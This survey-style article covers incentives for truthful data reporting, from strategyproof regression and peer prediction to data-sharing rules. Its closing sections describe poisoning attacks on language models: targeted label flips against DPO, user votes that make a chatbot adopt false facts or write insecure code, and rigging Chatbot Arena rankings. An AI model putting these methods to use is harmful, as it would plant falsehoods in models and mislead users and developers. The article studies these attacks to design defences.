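Papers on strategyproof regression often cite the clothing chain Zara, whose store managers used to send weekly stock requests to the central warehouses. SupplyChainBrain's *Combining Art With Science, Zara Competes With 'Fast Fashion'* reports, from an interview with the company's chief financial officer, that managers could ask for any quantity. Zara rewarded them mainly for their own store's sales, according to *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* by Caro and Gallien (2007), who worked with the company. Caro and Gallien believed that managers often asked for more than they needed when they expected a popular item to run short. This was their judgement of the incentives, and they give no figure for how much managers exaggerated.

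Zara then began forecasting demand from both managers' input and past sales, and using an optimisation model to set shipments. *Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process*, a 2010 article by Caro and colleagues, estimates from a controlled field experiment that the change raised sales by 3% to 4%. Less exaggeration may have contributed, but the new model also divided stock among stores more efficiently, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

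The case also fits the theorems less well than its popularity suggests. Under the old process, warehouse staff usually cut managers' requests by hand, so the exaggeration didn't begin as a response to regression. More importantly, a manager who is paid for sales may want as much stock as possible, not a forecast that matches the store's true demand. If three stores truly need 2, 4 and 9 units and every manager wants the highest possible estimate, the first can claim 100 and raise the median from 4 to 9.

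### Motives outside the theorems

The guarantees for regression assume that each reporter wants an accurate prediction for their own case. They don't cover a saboteur, or a reporter who gains from lying in some other way, such as a firm that reports low emissions to avoid a fine.

Bribery can also defeat a group-strategyproof rule, because the guarantee covers only the gains that reporters get from their predictions. In the earlier example with values 2, 4 and 9, if the second person reports 9, the median moves from 4 to 9. That is 5 points further from the second person's true value and 5 points closer to the third's. If the third person values each point at £10 and the second at £1, a £20 bribe from the third to the second leaves both better off.

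Strategyproof regression takes the features as known, so it does not protect against people who change their features instead of their labels. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) surveys the separate research on this problem and gives the example of someone who opens extra credit accounts to raise a credit score before applying for a loan.

Reporters may also be honest but careless. *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates with Strategic Data Sources* (Roussillon, Gast and colleagues, 2022) studies people who all benefit from an accurate model but must each put in effort to supply precise data. As more people take part, each contribution matters less, so everyone puts in less effort. If the effort required rises in proportion to precision, the model's error doesn't shrink to zero however many people join. Removing the reward for lying doesn't help because nobody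 is lying, so the learner has to reward effort, usually with payment.

### Strategyproof and robust rules compared

Chen and colleagues place strategic reporting between random error and sabotage, and say that methods designed for sabotage are often too pessimistic. A strategyproof rule can yield honest data even from people who would all have lied under another rule, whereas a robust method can tolerate only a much smaller share of liars. A rule can be strategyproof without being robust, and vice versa.

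| Rule | Strategyproof? | Robust to a few saboteurs? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or least squares | No | No |
| Median with fixed tie-breaking | Yes | Yes |
| Trimmed mean | No | Yes |
| Always use one named person's report | Yes | No, if that person is a saboteur |
| Absolute-loss regression | Yes | Only if nobody has too much leverage |
| Always answer 7 | Yes | Yes, but useless |

The trimmed mean gives reporters a reason to lie because those inside the trimming limits can still pull the average toward their own values. If five people hold the values 0, 2, 4, 9 and 20 and the learner drops the lowest and highest, the mean of the rest is 5. The person with 9 can report 19 and raise the mean to 8.3.

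Absolute-loss regression has the opposite weakness. Suppose ten small shops of size 1 and one large shop of size 5 report their sales, and the learner fits the formula "sales = a × size". With equal weights, the fitted a is a median of the shops' sales per unit of size, where each shop counts in proportion to its size. The large shop has 5 votes out of 15 and can't decide the result alone. Huang and colleagues' weights make each shop count in proportion to the square of its size, so the large shop has 25 votes out of 35. The rule is still strategyproof, but a saboteur who runs that shop can set a to any value. A learner who fears sabotage can reduce the large shop's weight without giving anyone a reason to lie, but the d + 1 guarantee then no longer applies.

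## Paying reporters for truthful answers

Strategyproof rules don't deter reporters from lying if they care only about their fee, as people who fill in surveys for a living may. The learner can instead make the fee depend on the answer, which is simple when someone can check the answer and much harder otherwise.

### Audits and penalties

Suppose a reporter can gain $5 by inventing a measurement instead of making it. The payer audits a share p of the records at random, each audit reveals the truth, and a reporter who is caught loses F. Lying then loses money on average if

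p × F > $5.

If a reporter gains $5 by lying, a 5% audit rate deters the lie only if the penalty is above $100. Most payers can't fine reporters and can only withhold money they still owe. If they owe $50, the audit rate must exceed 10%. The penalty includes everything a caught liar loses, so the prospect of losing future work also deters lying.

The payer must be able to withhold the $50 for each false record. If $50 is the most the payer can withhold from one person in total, someone who falsifies 11 records gains $55 and loses at most $50, so they profit even if they are certain to be caught. The payer then has to limit how many records each person can submit between audits.

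An audit also usually shows only that an answer is wrong, not that the reporter lied. Suppose honest raters judge yes-or-no items correctly 80% of the time, while guessing is right half the time and saves $5 worth of effort per item. An audit finds an error in 20% of honest answers and 50% of guesses, so guessing raises the expected penalty by only 0.3 × p × F, where p is the audit rate and F is the penalty for an error. If F is $50, p must exceed 33% to deter guessing. Honest raters then lose about $3.30 per item to penalties for mistakes, and the payer probably has to raise the fee to keep them.

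These rates deter people who weigh the odds. Catching someone who lies regardless depends on how many of their records the learner checks.

### Paying raters for agreeing with each other

Nobody can verify an opinion, and having an expert check a rating may cost more than the rating is worth. Peer prediction pays reporters based on how their answers compare with other reporters' answers. It aims for an honest equilibrium, in which nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest. This is weaker than strategyproofness because it depends on the others being honest.

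The simplest payment scheme pays 1 point when two raters agree. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, honest raters agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But two raters who call everything "good" always agree, so they earn more than honest raters without looking at what they rate.

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a rule that corrects this by using several items. The payer gives 1 point if two raters agree on an item they have both judged. The payer then takes one answer from each rater, on two different items, and subtracts 1 point if those answers agree. The table assumes that half the items are good.

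| What the two raters do | Agree on the shared item | Agree on different items | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always says "good" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both copy an irrelevant cue | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One is honest, the other copies the cue | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The cue can be any easily seen feature that half the items have, such as an essay being longer than two pages. Raters who all call the long essays "good" earn nearly three times as much as a group of honest raters would, and they don't have to read the essays. An honest rater among them earns nothing, so none of them has a reason to switch to honest ratings.

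Copying the cue can be profitable even if some raters stay honest. If a share x of raters copy it and the rest are honest, copying earns 0.50x on average and honesty earns 0.18(1 − x). Copying therefore earns more once x exceeds about 26%, and the threshold is lower if honest rating takes effort. A rare cue is less profitable. If all raters copy a cue that is present in a share q of the items, they earn 2q(1 − q) on average, which exceeds the 0.18 they would earn if all were honest only when q is between 10% and 90%.

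### Experiments with human subjects

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people find such agreements without talking to each other. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk played children who each receive a sweet from the same house. One type of house gives out M&Ms 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both give gummy bears the rest of the time. Each player saw their own sweet and reported a kind of sweet to a clown, who paid them based on how their report compared with the others'. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of each other's earlier reports.

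The four payment rules came from an older family that uses one item at a time. Under each of them, honesty was an equilibrium.

| Rule | Pay per round if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that settled on a fixed pattern of claims | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&Ms) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | About 46% on M&Ms | About 5% at most |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 for either | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
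| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80, and anyone gains by switching | Under 5%, with three players against one | None |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on M&Ms | None |

Rules 3 and 4 removed the reward for unanimous false claims, but players didn't become honest. Under rule 3, more than half of them answered almost at random, perhaps because the payments were too complicated. In a fifth version, 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two thirds of them were honest throughout, compared with 15% to 20% under rules 1, 3 and 4.

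The setup of this comparison favours flat pay. The people who received it saw nobody else's claims, so they had no one to coordinate with, and honesty took no effort because everyone had already seen their sweet. If raters had to read essays first, flat pay would give them no reason to do so. Gao and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes about as much effort as strategic behaviour. They didn't test the rule that uses several items.

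Other tests were more favourable. Gao and colleagues describe a survey in which a related scheme raised the share of psychologists who admitted to questionable research practices. Garcin and Faltings (2014), in *Swissnoise*, found that peer prediction could perform about as well as prediction markets on an online polling platform. Neither result shows how many people told the truth.

### Spot checks compared with peer prediction

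Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that the problem with cues is unavoidable if the payer works only from raters' reports and doesn't know in advance how honest answers are distributed. Such a payer can't tell whether raters are reporting an essay's quality or an irrelevant cue, such as its length. Of any two kinds of information raters could report, one pays at least as well as the other, and that one may be the cue. If judging quality also takes effort, then in some settings every rater is better off when all of them report the cue.

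They recommend a simpler scheme in which the payer compares some answers with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and pays a flat amount for the rest. Suppose the evaluator is always right and the payer scores the checked answers with the same rule as before. Honest raters then average 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 points on a checked item, and raters who copy the cue average 0. If reading an essay takes effort worth 0.03 points, checking just over 10% of answers makes honesty the better choice, whatever the other raters do.

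Using peer prediction for the unchecked answers makes matters worse. If everyone copies the cue, each rater earns 0.50 on every unchecked item, compared with 0.18 if everyone is honest. For honesty to pay the group better, the share of checked answers p must satisfy

0.30p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.03 > 0.50(1 − p),

which means that p must exceed 56%. Gao and colleagues proved that flat pay never needs more checks than the combined scheme for any of the peer-prediction rules they examined, given some mild conditions. They also report that a peer-grading system of this kind worked well over three years of a large university course.

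Defenders of peer prediction can reply that this standard is too demanding. The 56% check rate is needed to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, but peer prediction needs no checks if honesty only has to be one equilibrium among several. To coordinate on a dishonest equilibrium, strangers must also settle on the same cue, and essays offer many. Spot checks also don't help with matters of opinion, which have no trusted answer to check against.

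Some designs avoid the impossibility result by changing its assumptions. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) aims to make honesty the natural equilibrium to choose, but the payer must know how honest answers are distributed. Gao and colleagues describe another design, by de Alfaro and others, that arranges students in layers. A teacher checks the top layer, and each student below earns rewards for agreeing with students in the layer above. Students in the top layer have a reason to be honest, so those in the second layer do too, and so on down. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, although the teacher checks only a few students. The proof requires all students to know which layer they are in.

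Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several reward rules on three million peer assessments from online courses, and included raters who coordinate on uninformative cues. Simulations on existing grades help compare the size of the rewards, but they can't show how students would behave once they knew the rule. Spot checks with flat pay therefore seem safer where a trusted evaluator is available.

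### Crowds that include saboteurs

Both approaches assume raters want the money. *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) considers a crowd in which a share α of the raters are malicious and may collude, while the rest are self-interested. The malicious raters ignore their own pay, but they can distort the pay of the self-interested raters, giving them a reason to lie.

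The payment depends on how much information two raters' answers share. The payer counts how often each pair of answers occurs on the same item and compares this with how often it would occur if the raters answered independently. In the earlier example, two honest raters both rate 34% of the items "good", compared with 25% if their answers were unrelated. Each of the four possible pairs of answers differs from its frequency under independence by 0.09, and the payment is half the sum of these differences, or 0.18. A rater who changes answers without looking at the items again can't increase the shared information, so lying doesn't raise the expected payment.

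If the payer compares each rater with one randomly chosen partner, the guarantee allows for a distortion of about 4α, however many tasks there are. At α = 5% this is 0.20, more than the 0.18 that honesty earns, so the guarantee is useless. A more robust version works as follows:

1. To pay one rater, divide the tasks evenly among all the other raters, so that each of them is compared with this rater on K tasks.
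2. Treat each set of K pairs of answers as a batch. At most about a share α of the batches involve a malicious rater.
3. Use a robust learning algorithm to estimate how often each pair of answers occurs in the honest batches.
4. Pay the rater according to the shared information in that estimate.

The estimate's error is of order α/√K, so it shrinks as the number of tasks, K, grows. When batches are larger, honest ones are more alike and false ones are easier to detect. Having more records per participant has the same effect in federated training.

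The proof requires α to be below 1/900 and every pair of raters to be equally likely to give any combination of answers. The learning theorem it relies on needs on the order of (4 + K)/α² raters for yes-or-no questions. At α = 1/900 and K = 1, about four million people must each answer every question. Schoenebeck and colleagues note that a better learning algorithm would immediately improve these figures, so reducing the payment problem to a robust learning problem is more useful than the mechanism.

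A second version, for tasks that have a correct answer, estimates that answer from other raters' reports and pays each rater according to how much information their reports share with those estimates. Neither version covers raters who copy a cue, because in the model each rater has only one piece of information about each task.

### Sharing data without rewarding fabrication

Organisations that collect data often trade it with each other instead of selling it. Suppose 25 laboratories want to estimate the average level of a pollutant. Measurements have a standard deviation of 10, and each laboratory wants to minimise the sum of its squared error and 0.01 for every measurement it makes. A laboratory working alone does best with 100 measurements, which give a total of 100/100 + 1 = 2. If all 25 make 20 measurements each and share them, each laboratory's total falls to 100/500 + 0.2 = 0.4.

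But a laboratory that makes no measurements and uses the other 480 has a cost of only 100/480, or about 0.21. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) showed that under plain sharing, the whole group in equilibrium makes only about as many measurements as one laboratory would make alone. Requiring 20 measurements from everyone doesn't help if a laboratory can submit 20 invented numbers and leave them out of its own estimate. It could also make two real measurements and invent 18 similar ones.

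Their rule gives worse data to a laboratory whose submission looks different from the others':

1. Choose 20 of the other laboratories' measurements at random and hand them over unchanged.
2. Compare their average with the average of the laboratory's own submission.
3. Add random noise to the rest of the others' measurements before handing them over. The variance of the noise is proportional to the square of the difference between the two averages.

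Two honestly reported averages of 20 measurements each differ by chance, with an average squared difference of 10. The rule sets the noise variance to at least 20 times the squared difference, so honest laboratories receive noise with an average variance of at least 200. A laboratory that made only two real measurements can expect a squared difference of at least 55 and a noise variance of at least 1,100. With the right multiplier, making 20 measurements and reporting them honestly is an equilibrium. The noise makes honest laboratories' estimates less accurate, but the group's total cost is at most twice the lowest possible.

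This result assumes normally distributed data with a known variance, though a slightly weaker version holds more generally. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* that comparing averages can reward fabrication when the data are yes-or-no answers. In their alternative, the payer predicts the other participants' data from each participant's submission and penalises that participant for the prediction error.

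A simplified example shows why fabrication backfires. Suppose a participant has ten real answers, eight of them "yes", and extreme proportions have been rare in the past. The payer's best prediction might be that 71% of the others said "yes". If the participant invents 90 more answers in the same proportions, the payer treats them as real and predicts 79%. This prediction is worse on average because the payer has counted ten real answers as a hundred.

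That version requires the payer to know in advance which results are likely. Clinton and colleagues also designed a version that doesn't, and tested it on text. When a participant with 500 real sentences added 500 written by a small language model, the average penalty rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. Standard statistical comparisons, including the comparison of averages, also penalised the invented sentences, and the results for photographs of flowers were similar. The participant in these tests did not try to choose fabrications that would lower the penalty. For the new method, a theorem limits how much a participant could gain by trying, and the limit shrinks as the amount of data grows.

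Participants can also hide data. A firm that shares data with competitors may declare only part of its dataset, because it can still use the rest itself. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) gives a sharing contract under which firms gain nothing by hiding data, provided that each extra record improves a firm's precision by less than the one before.

Rules that compare participants' data need enough honest data from other participants. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* examines the problem this causes when some participants can collect data more cheaply than others. Having them collect most of the data would be cheapest, but it would leave little data from others to check theirs against.

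Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, study a market in which a broker pays contributors to collect data and sells the results to buyers. In the equilibrium they propose, the two contributors with the lowest costs collect all the data. An earlier version, *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025), proves that a lone contributor could submit invented numbers for the same pay, because the broker would have nothing to compare them with. Chen and colleagues also proved that no useful mechanism for this market can make honesty the best choice regardless of what the others do, so two contributors who agree to invent matching data could both get paid.

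A trusted sample can prevent this. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) value data by how well the resulting model performs on a validation set that the sources haven't seen. Each source's reward depends on how much its data improves models trained on various combinations of the other sources' data. Duplicating records or adding noise then lowers a source's expected reward if the others are honest. Two sources also can't make invented data look valuable just by agreeing with each other.

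## Training on human preferences and user votes

Chatbot developers train their models partly on opinions about which answers are better. Some of these opinions come from paid raters, and others come from users who click thumbs up or down. Developers can't check these opinions against a true value, and payment rules don't influence users who vote for free.

### How comparisons train a model

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r, called its reward, and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

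σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model on many such comparisons to predict the reward of any answer. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers with high predicted rewards. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from a reference model, usually its version from before this stage.

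Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves. For each answer, let D be the logarithm of the chatbot's probability of giving it divided by the reference model's probability. The training error on a pair is then

−log σ(β(D_preferred − D_rejected)),

where β controls how strongly training resists drift. Training lowers this error by making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. A flipped label swaps the two, so it pushes the chatbot towards the answer the rater liked less.

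### Random flips and chosen flips

Suppose 100 honest raters compare A and B, and 73 prefer A. The fitted reward gap is about 1. If random errors flip 30% of the labels, about 59 will favour A (73 × 0.7 + 27 × 0.3), and the gap shrinks to 0.37. The chatbot learns to prefer A, but too weakly. If an adversary flips 30 of the labels that favour A, only 43 still favour it, and the chatbot learns to prefer B.

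A learner who knows that chance flips a share η of the labels can undo the damage. If a share q of the labels favours A, the estimated honest share is

(q − η) / (1 − 2η).

For the random flips, the correction gives (0.592 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.73, which is the true value. For the adversary's flips, it gives (0.43 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.325, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected 0.43.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) found the same thing in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, where they tested a version of DPO with this correction. They measured the distance between a trained model's choices and those of a model trained on clean labels, where 0 means identical. When 30% of labels were flipped at random, the correction reduced the distance from 0.041 to 0.010. But when 30% were flipped to steer the model towards a chosen target, the correction increased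 the distance from 0.289 to 1.079.

### Dropping the pairs where a lie could do most harm

Yang and colleagues propose a different defence, Trim-K Robust-DPO. It removes the pairs on which a false label could do the most damage, without trying to identify which labels are false.

The theory covers log-linear models. These describe each answer by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and training adjusts only the weight given to each feature. In such a model, flipping a pair's label changes that pair's gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the current weights are. The size of this change is the pair's impact score. Two nearly identical answers have a score close to zero. A flip reverses the direction of the difference but not its size, so the learner can calculate the score without knowing whether the label is already false. The method then has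 three steps:

1. Calculate the impact score of each of the N pairs.
2. Drop the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is an upper limit on the number of flipped labels.
3. Train on the remaining pairs with DPO.

Let δ be the highest remaining score. Even if all K flips remained after trimming, they could shift the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K). Dropping pairs also loses honest information, which shifts the gradient by at most (Kδ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the dropped scores. The total shift is at most the sum of these two bounds. If training stays within a bounded region and the remaining pairs are varied enough, this sum limits how far the final model can be from one trained on clean data, however long training lasts.

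With N = 1,000, K = 100, S = 150 and δ = 1, the limits are 0.11 for the surviving flips and 0.25 for the lost information, or 0.36 together. Without trimming, 100 flips could shift the average gradient by at most S/N = 0.15. The guaranteed limit is always worse with trimming, because S/N is one of the terms in the trimmed bound. The 0.25 is a worst case, though. If the dropped pairs carry much the same information as the others, dropping them loses almost nothing and the total is close to 0.11. Trimming is a good idea only if the high-impact pairs are largely redundant, or if the liars are known to concentrate on them.

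The guarantee also fails if there are more than K flips. It doesn't extend to a full neural network, where the effect of a flip changes during training, so a score calculated at the start may be wrong later.

### Trim-K on clean and falsified data

The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. Yang and colleagues trained a small model with 384 adjustable weights on top of a frozen text encoder. They flipped 30% of the labels and set K to the exact number of flips, 48,000. They describe this rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. The table gives the distance from the model trained on clean labels, so lower is better.

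| Method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-impact pairs | Flips towards a chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO corrected for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with a penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The penalty helps keep the weights near their starting values. WDPO is an earlier method for cases where the people who supplied the preferences differ from those who will use the model.

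Trim-K did very well when the flips were on the highest-impact pairs, because it removed all of them. Against the targeted flips, it did worse than no defence. It removed only 42% of those flipped pairs, along with about 28,000 honestly labelled pairs, so the share of false labels fell from 30% to 25%. Adding the penalty to Trim-K helped a lot, but the penalty alone accounts for most of the improvement.

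WDPO had the lowest distance under the targeted attack. Its distance was about 0.1 in every test, even on clean data (0.096), where plain DPO's distance is zero by definition.

Defences also do harm when nobody lies. On clean data, with K still set to 48,000, Trim-K's distance was 0.018. A softer version that reduces the weight of high-impact pairs instead of dropping them had a distance of 0.007. The penalty's distance was 0.069, more than 30% random flips caused in undefended DPO.

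Yang and colleagues then ran the targeted attack on smaller samples of 6,000 training pairs each, taken from the earlier dataset, from HH-RLHF (a set of comparisons released by Anthropic), and from UltraFeedback-Binarized. The distances in these tests use a different scale from those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with a penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
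| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback-Binarized | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

With 5% of the labels flipped, the penalty at least doubled the distance on all three datasets. At 30% it reduced the distance substantially, and trimming added very little. Plain Trim-K never beat DPO at any rate tested. In another experiment, with 20% of the labels flipped, the team chose K by comparing the results with a model trained on clean data, which a real learner couldn't do. Even then, the best choice for plain Trim-K was K = 0 in eight of nine runs. So a developer who expects a few per cent of targeted flips has little reason to trim, and one who fears far more should probably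 start with the penalty.

Some adversaries can change the answers in a pair as well as the label. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study an adversary who inspects all the data and arbitrarily changes a share ε of the records. They consider several agents, each with its own preferences, and measure error by how much agents could gain by departing from the plan the learner recommends. If the honest data cover every kind of behaviour well, the error from falsification is nearly proportional to ε. If they cover only a good plan and departures from it by one agent at a time, the error is of order √ε. With 1% false records, ignoring constants, the error is 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Collecting more varied comparisons can therefore help defend against falsification.

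### Learners that collect comparisons as they go

Many systems keep gathering feedback while in use. The natural measure is then regret, the total amount by which the learner's choices fall short of the best ones over T rounds. In a September 2026 preprint, Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, let an adversary see each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, up to C flips in all. The learner gets one comparison per round. If it knows how its actions affect its surroundings, its regret is at most of order

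(d/κ)√(T/α) + dC/(κα),

where d is the number of reward features and κ measures how strongly raters' answers respond to differences in reward. The learner cares about the average outcome among the worst share α of cases, and α = 1 gives the ordinary average.

Only the second part depends on lies, and it grows in proportion to C. When α is 1, the two parts are equal at C = √T. Leaving out constants, 100 flips in 10,000 rounds are then enough to double the bound. If the objective counts only the worst 5% of outcomes, 22 flips are enough, since lies about rare bad cases matter more. The harm per round from a fixed number of flips shrinks as T grows, but it stays constant if a liar keeps flipping 1% of the labels.

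The algorithm achieves this by giving less weight to comparisons where its estimate is very uncertain, because a single false label has the most influence there. It sets each weight before receiving the label, so an adversary can't use the label to raise the weight. But the algorithm must be given an upper limit on C, just as Trim-K must be given K.

Asking several sources about each comparison helps with random errors and much less with persistent ones. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, measure each source's total deviation ω (omega) from an ideal rater, added up over all rounds. A source that is ten percentage points too likely to favour long answers in 200 rounds has an ω of 20. With M sources, their algorithm has regret of order

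√(T/M) + ω,

and no method can do better than the larger of the two terms, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 rounds, four sources and ω = 20, this is 50 + 20 = 70. With 100 sources it is 10 + 20 = 30, and no number of extra sources can bring it below 20 if they may all lean the same way. A learner who pools the labels and treats them as sound can have regret of order ω√T, which is 2,000 here.

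### Raters who want to steer the model

These bounds assume that some labels are false without modelling why. Some raters falsify their labels because they want the finished chatbot to suit them. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study k raters with different tastes and a developer who wants to maximise their average satisfaction.

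One of their examples has two raters and two possible answers. Suppose the first rater cares only about wit and the second only about detail. Answer A scores ½ on both, and answer B scores ¾ on wit and 0 on detail. If both raters are honest, A is worth ½ + ½ = 1 in total and B is worth ¾, so the developer chooses A. If the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as they like wit, A's apparent total drops to ½ and the developer chooses B. The first rater's satisfaction then rises from ½ to ¾, and the second's falls from ½ to 0.

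Pessimistic Social Welfare is an existing method that maximises a cautious estimate of average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct cases in which a single strategic rater among k brings the average under this method close to zero, although a policy close to the best possible score was available. They also show that raters can benefit from lying under MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to protect the least satisfied rater.

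A fully strategyproof method would remove raters' motive to misreport, but in general it sacrifices too much average satisfaction to be worthwhile. Choosing a policy for everyone is a form of voting, and Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a strategyproof voting rule over three or more options must either let one fixed voter decide or only ever choose between two fixed options. Suppose one of 100 raters always decides. That rater values policy X at 1 and Y at slightly less, while the other 99 value X at 0 and Y at 1. The rule chooses X, with an average satisfaction of 0.01, when Y would have given almost 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average. Strategyproof regression avoids this limit because each reporter wants only an accurate prediction for their own case, whereas all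 raters have to share one chatbot.

They avoid the limit by restricting the problem and accepting a small motive to lie:

1. Estimate each rater's preferences separately, as a list of weights on known features.
2. Find the range of weights that each rater's comparisons can't rule out.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across the raters, for every combination of weights within those ranges.
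4. Choose the policy whose worst result over all these medians is best.

The main assumption is that the model can adjust each feature independently. If it can, and the estimates are perfect, the developer only has to choose between more and less of each feature. The sign of the median weight decides this by majority, so users gain nothing by exaggerating. The assumption fails in the example with wit and detail, because no answer combines a wit of ¾ with a detail of ½. It would often fail for real text too, since a longer answer usually has more detail and takes longer to read.

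With d features and n comparisons per rater, nobody can gain more than an amount of order √(d/n) by lying, multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. If everyone is honest, average satisfaction falls short of the best by at most the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where the second term also has a coverage factor. Having more raters reduces the first term but increases the second. With 10 features and 100 raters, leaving out constants and the coverage factor, getting the second term down to 0.1 would take ten million comparisons from each rater. That may partly reflect the proof, because the lower limit that Kleine Buening and colleagues give for any method doesn't contain the extra factor of k.

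The method also requires the developer to know that k raters are k different people, because someone who controls most of the accounts can set every median.

### Votes from anyone with an account

A company that hires 200 raters knows roughly how many people it would take to corrupt half of them. On an open website, one person can keep opening accounts. If 1,000 honest people vote once each and a liar votes once from each of m accounts, the corrupted fraction is

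ε = m / (1,000 + m).

With 1,000 honest voters, an attacker needs 111 fake accounts to make up 10% of all voters and 1,000 to make up half, at which point every guarantee that assumes an honest majority fails. The honest voters don't limit how many accounts the attacker can create. The learner can only make accounts harder to get, for instance by requiring a phone number, or count votes only from people it has verified. If each account costs $2, reaching 10% costs about $220 with 1,000 honest voters and about $220,000 with a million.

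A large honest crowd gives little protection on topics that few people ask about. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied whether one ordinary user could change what a chatbot states as fact. The user could choose what to ask and how to vote, but couldn't write the chatbot's answers or edit its training data. The false claims included fake financial news and statements about an invented animal called a "wag". The team also tried to make models write insecure code.

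The first experiment tested how much preference training could change a model if someone inserted false answers directly into the data, which an ordinary user can't do. With 2,000 training examples, 10% of them false, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

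Hillel and colleagues then removed the special access and relied on votes alone. They report that hundreds of interactions were enough to make a model adopt a false claim and repeat it in contexts very different from those where the user had voted. The effect appeared with both DPO and KTO, which learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes instead of pairs. This contradicts the common view that preference training affects only tone and style.

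The experiments simulated both the users and the retraining, on models with about 7 billion parameters. In a training set of 2,000 examples, 200 false ones are 10%, but among a million votes they would be 0.02%. The result for 2,000 examples doesn't show that such a small share would work. However, as with planted documents in pretraining, the number of false examples may matter more than their share, because few honest users vote on answers about wags.

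Hillel and colleagues call for auditing user feedback and for more caution about training on it unfiltered. It would also make sense to use votes mainly for things users know best, such as whether an answer was clear, and to check factual claims against other sources. Even an honest thumbs-up from someone who asked a question is poor evidence that the answer was true.

### Rigging a leaderboard

User votes also determine public rankings of models. On Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into Bradley–Terry scores. A high rank is valuable publicity, so developers and their supporters have a motive to cheat.

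Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated vote rigging on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models, rather than on the live site. The obvious method, voting for one model whenever it appears, is slow because the site had over 190 models and each appeared in only about 1% of contests. A concurrent study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues found that raising a model by one place this way takes more than 10,000 interactions with the site.

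But the site estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. By using every contest, Min and colleagues could raise a model's rank with hundreds of false votes. In one simulation, false votes raised Microsoft's Phi-3-small by 15 places, while adding about 27,000 ordinary votes instead raised it by one.

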